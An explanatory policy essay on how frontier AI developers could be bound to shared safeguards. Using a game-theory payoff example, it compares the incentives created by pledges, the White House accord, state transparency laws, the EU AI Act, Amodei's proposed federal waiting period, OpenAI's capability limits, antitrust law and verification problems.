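Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period on every frontier developer, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted alone. A company that would fall behind if it adopted a safeguard alone may be able to adopt it if its rivals must do the same. Companies and governments have tried to commit developers to shared safeguards through pledges, an open letter, a voluntary accord and several laws. So far, none of these limits how fast AI may advance, and few carry a penalty large enough to matter to a leading developer.

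### Why a joint rule costs less

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, could each spend three months testing every new model before releasing it. Their expected yearly profits are:

| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | $10 billion each | A gets $3 billion, B gets $12 billion |
| **A skips the tests** | A gets $12 billion, B gets $3 billion | $6 billion each |

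If B tests, A earns $2 billion more by skipping the tests. If B skips them, A earns $3 billion more by skipping them too. B has the same incentives, so both skip the tests and earn $6 billion each, although each would earn $10 billion if both tested. A company that tests loses customers to its rival only if the rival moves faster by skipping the tests.

In the earlier example of two companies that could delay training, each was willing to wait if it trusted the other enough. Here even complete trust would not help, because a company does best by skipping the tests whatever its rival does.

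A penalty can change this. Suppose a regulator catches half of all breaches and the fine is $5 billion. A company that skips the tests then expects to pay $2.5 billion, which is more than it gains if its rival tests but less than it gains if its rival skips them too. Each company will then test if it expects the other to, so trust becomes useful again. A fine of more than $6 billion would make testing the better choice whatever the other company does.

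Reliable verification can work without any fine. Suppose nobody may release a model until an inspector confirms the tests, and a company caught skipping them has to run them late and earns $8 billion instead of $12 billion. If the inspector catches nine breaches out of ten, skipping the tests against a careful rival earns an average of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 12, or $8.4 billion, compared with $10 billion for testing. Testing remains the better choice as long as the inspector catches more than half of all breaches.

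In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who thinks American AI companies feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. The researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees that they are in one. He argued in August 2026 that AI had become so dangerous that a company would be right to stop alone, and that this would make it easier for others to stop.

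Irving acknowledged that his claim depends on the size of the danger. If skipping the tests exposes a company to an extra expected loss of $4 billion from its own system, skipping them is worth $8 billion against a careful rival and $2 billion against a careless one. Testing is then better in both cases. The danger deters skipping as a fine would, but only if the company's leaders believe in it and it threatens the company itself.

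### OpenAI's pledge to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AI development could become a race without time for precautions. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

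If OpenAI kept this promise, it would stop racing rather than slow down. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to success. Anthropic is the obvious candidate today, but OpenAI could avoid the obligation by believing that it was ahead.

The pledge's status is unclear. In April, Altman (2026) set out a new list of company principles in *Our principles*. The list omits the pledge, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman instead expects periods in which OpenAI will work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further." He also promises openness about when and why the company's principles change, but does not explain the pledge's absence. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, so the company had stopped emphasizing the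 promise without formally withdrawing it.

### The July letter and the White House accord

In July 2026, scientists at leading AI companies and others signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking for the means to slow AI development later if necessary, not for an immediate pause. According to thezvi, most signatories still want rapid progress. One signatory, Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Another, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%.

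The letter is not binding, which probably made it easier for people with such different views to sign. It could still make each company more confident that the others would accept a joint rule. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders went further and asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause immediately, citing promises their companies had made in earlier safety policies.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei welcomed it as support for steps similar to his own proposal to put evaluators inside AI companies. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Two months after signing it, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions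 without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

### State and European law

Illinois's SB 315 is one of a group of state transparency laws, which are based on the idea that developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that Anthropic helped to pass. He explains that legislators could not write precise safety rules before they knew what form the dangers would take, but disclosure would provide evidence for better rules later.

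Disclosure can expose a company that breaks its own rules, but it does not determine how strict those rules should be. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the $2 billion that A gains in the example by skipping the tests. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that a company could keep one set of documents for the law and another for its real decisions.

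The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers that offer such models in the EU must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to examine these models and to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

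For a company with revenue of $67 billion, about four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the maximum fine would be $2 billion. That would cancel A's gain over a careful rival only if the Commission were certain to catch A. Losing access to the European market could cost much more. But the law mainly covers models that developers place on that market, so it does less to restrict a model that a company uses only for its own research.

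| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter pledge | OpenAI | Stop competing with a careful project close to success, and help it | OpenAI | Damage to its reputation |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | Nothing, though it calls for preparations to slow down | Nobody | None |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Outside auditors | No legal penalty |
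| Illinois SB 315 and similar state laws | Developers of advanced models | Disclosure of safety procedures and tests, and incident reports | State authorities | In California, up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, and possible loss of the market |

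### Amodei's proposal for a federal law

In June, Amodei compared advanced AI to airplanes and proposed mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. He thought AI might eventually require stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials, but did not want to "get ahead of ourselves."

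By November 30 he wanted rules for development as well as release. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before selling it. They would have to report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed private organizations would test and audit models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous.
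- Independent evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve later ones. The agency could extend the wait considerably, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
- The law would slow the most advanced development, either by limiting the computing power companies spend on new capabilities or by blocking models that passed certain thresholds without adequate safeguards.

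Amodei prefers the thresholds and would let the agency set them. Unlike Anthropic's voluntary rules, this would take the final decision away from the company waiting to release its product. He also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules.

A rule that let a regulator block training and internal use would close the gap in laws that apply mainly to release, but the regulator would have to judge a model before anyone had seen what it could do. Mowshowitz supports the proposals but doubts that tests and audits will restrain anyone unless the law specifies what counts as failure. The leading companies already test their models and use outside testers.

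### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

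A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit capability growth to a certain rate per year, and proposed an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. The 2026 statement gives much less detail about enforcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

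OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and decided to publish its own scores over time, despite their value to competitors.

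OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stop at the agreed score and keep improving the model in other ways. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Perplexity is also a poor gauge of how far a model exceeds people, since even early language models predicted text better than people could. Amodei nevertheless welcomed it as a step toward a common measure.

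Both companies want developers to prove they have better safeguards before building more capable models. They differ mainly on who decides, since Amodei wants a law and OpenAI describes standards that developers would share. In the payoff example, a shared standard without inspections or penalties would not change any of the payoffs.

### Competition law

Antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to postpone their next models, customers would wait longer and might pay more for existing ones, much as they would under a cartel. Regulators have reason to suspect even cooperation on technical standards. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

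Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, The Indian Express reported. But Altman said companies could start giving the public more confidence without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He mentioned independent auditors and written safety cases, which OpenAI now prepares before certain large training runs.

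They may both be right, because they address different things. A company can hire an auditor or publish its safety methods without agreeing with anyone to slow down. A joint delay carries a much greater legal risk.

Hammond suggested an agreement modeled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical equipment supplies during the pandemic. Under such an agreement, AI developers could share security practices, fund independent tests and follow a common procedure for delays. A law that required each company to wait would avoid the antitrust problem altogether, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with each other.

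### Checking compliance

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argues, as Bostrom did, that AI is much harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Companies can train models inside private data centers, and outsiders may never notice a better algorithm. American companies also supply AI for the military's classified networks, which adds to the secrecy. Models might also advance several generations while governments negotiate an agreement about the first.

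These difficulties affect some rules more than others. The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could look for them without learning how a model works. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that tracking computing power and energy could make an international agency practical. The 60-to-90-day wait is harder to check because the company may already be running the new model for permitted safety work. Inspectors would need records of what employees asked it to do.

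Embedded evaluators could examine such records. Amodei expects voluntary coordination to work better if permanent evaluators can confirm what companies are doing. But Mowshowitz says AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The same difficulty arose when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report. If evaluators announce only whether a company has obeyed a rule, other companies have to trust the evaluators.

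Without verification, a promise to slow down if everybody else does may not constrain a developer at all. In June, Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown or pause that would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept," because at least one developer would always refuse. The criticism is unfair to conditional promises, which protect a careful company from careless rivals, but it is a good reason to ask what Anthropic would do while the condition remains unmet.

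### Developers in China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Trump has cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down. Amodei also opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and wants to protect that lead with chip export controls and measures against model theft.

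His proposed wait would slow a developer only slightly at first, taking 40 to 60 days of research a year by the earlier estimate. At that rate, a six-month lead over China would last three to four and a half years, assuming nothing else changed. Waiting alone would become much more dangerous once a model could build its successor in a week. A rival without the rule could then make as much progress in about five weeks as a developer under a 60-day wait would make in a year.

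A Chinese developer would first have to reach that stage itself. The United States leads by six to 12 months, so it would have roughly that long to secure a common rule after its own models reached that stage. Export controls might lengthen this period by keeping chips from Chinese developers, but they may also make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate.

In September the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios and Reuters. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." They planned to hold their next exchange by November. Amodei praised the incident channel in his November 30 essay. It could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident and perhaps build some of the trust a stronger agreement would need, but it does not limit what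 either country may build.

### Whether the rules protect incumbents

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture," in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Other critics cited by Fudan University argued that a pause would protect Anthropic's position by making it harder for new companies to enter the market. Fixed costs can have this effect. If compliance costs $100 million a year, a company with revenue of $67 billion pays 0.15% of it, while one with $500 million pays 20%.

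*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers a partial solution, which is to regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of particular models or uses. The main reason is that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, so rules about models quickly become outdated. Small companies would be exempt until they grew large enough to threaten the leaders.

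The effect on competition also depends on the rule. A requirement for expensive safeguards favors companies that can afford them. A waiting period could do the opposite, because the company whose new model speeds up research the most would lose the most by waiting. If models that only matched existing ones were exempt, followers could catch up while the leader waited. Full liability, which Amodei insists on, would leave Anthropic open to lawsuits too.

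The economist Alex Tabarrok has a different reply, according to UA.News. He thinks regulatory capture usually takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and many people distrust the industry. In October, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's leading lobbyists promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further in most areas. If the leak influenced him, it supports Tabarrok's point, though it also shows why the public should not leave the drafting to Anthropic.

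A regulator could also misuse its power. In February 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An administration with the power to block a model could punish a company in the same way and cite safety as the reason. Amodei's June proposal would limit that power to the four dangers on his list and include protections against political favoritism.
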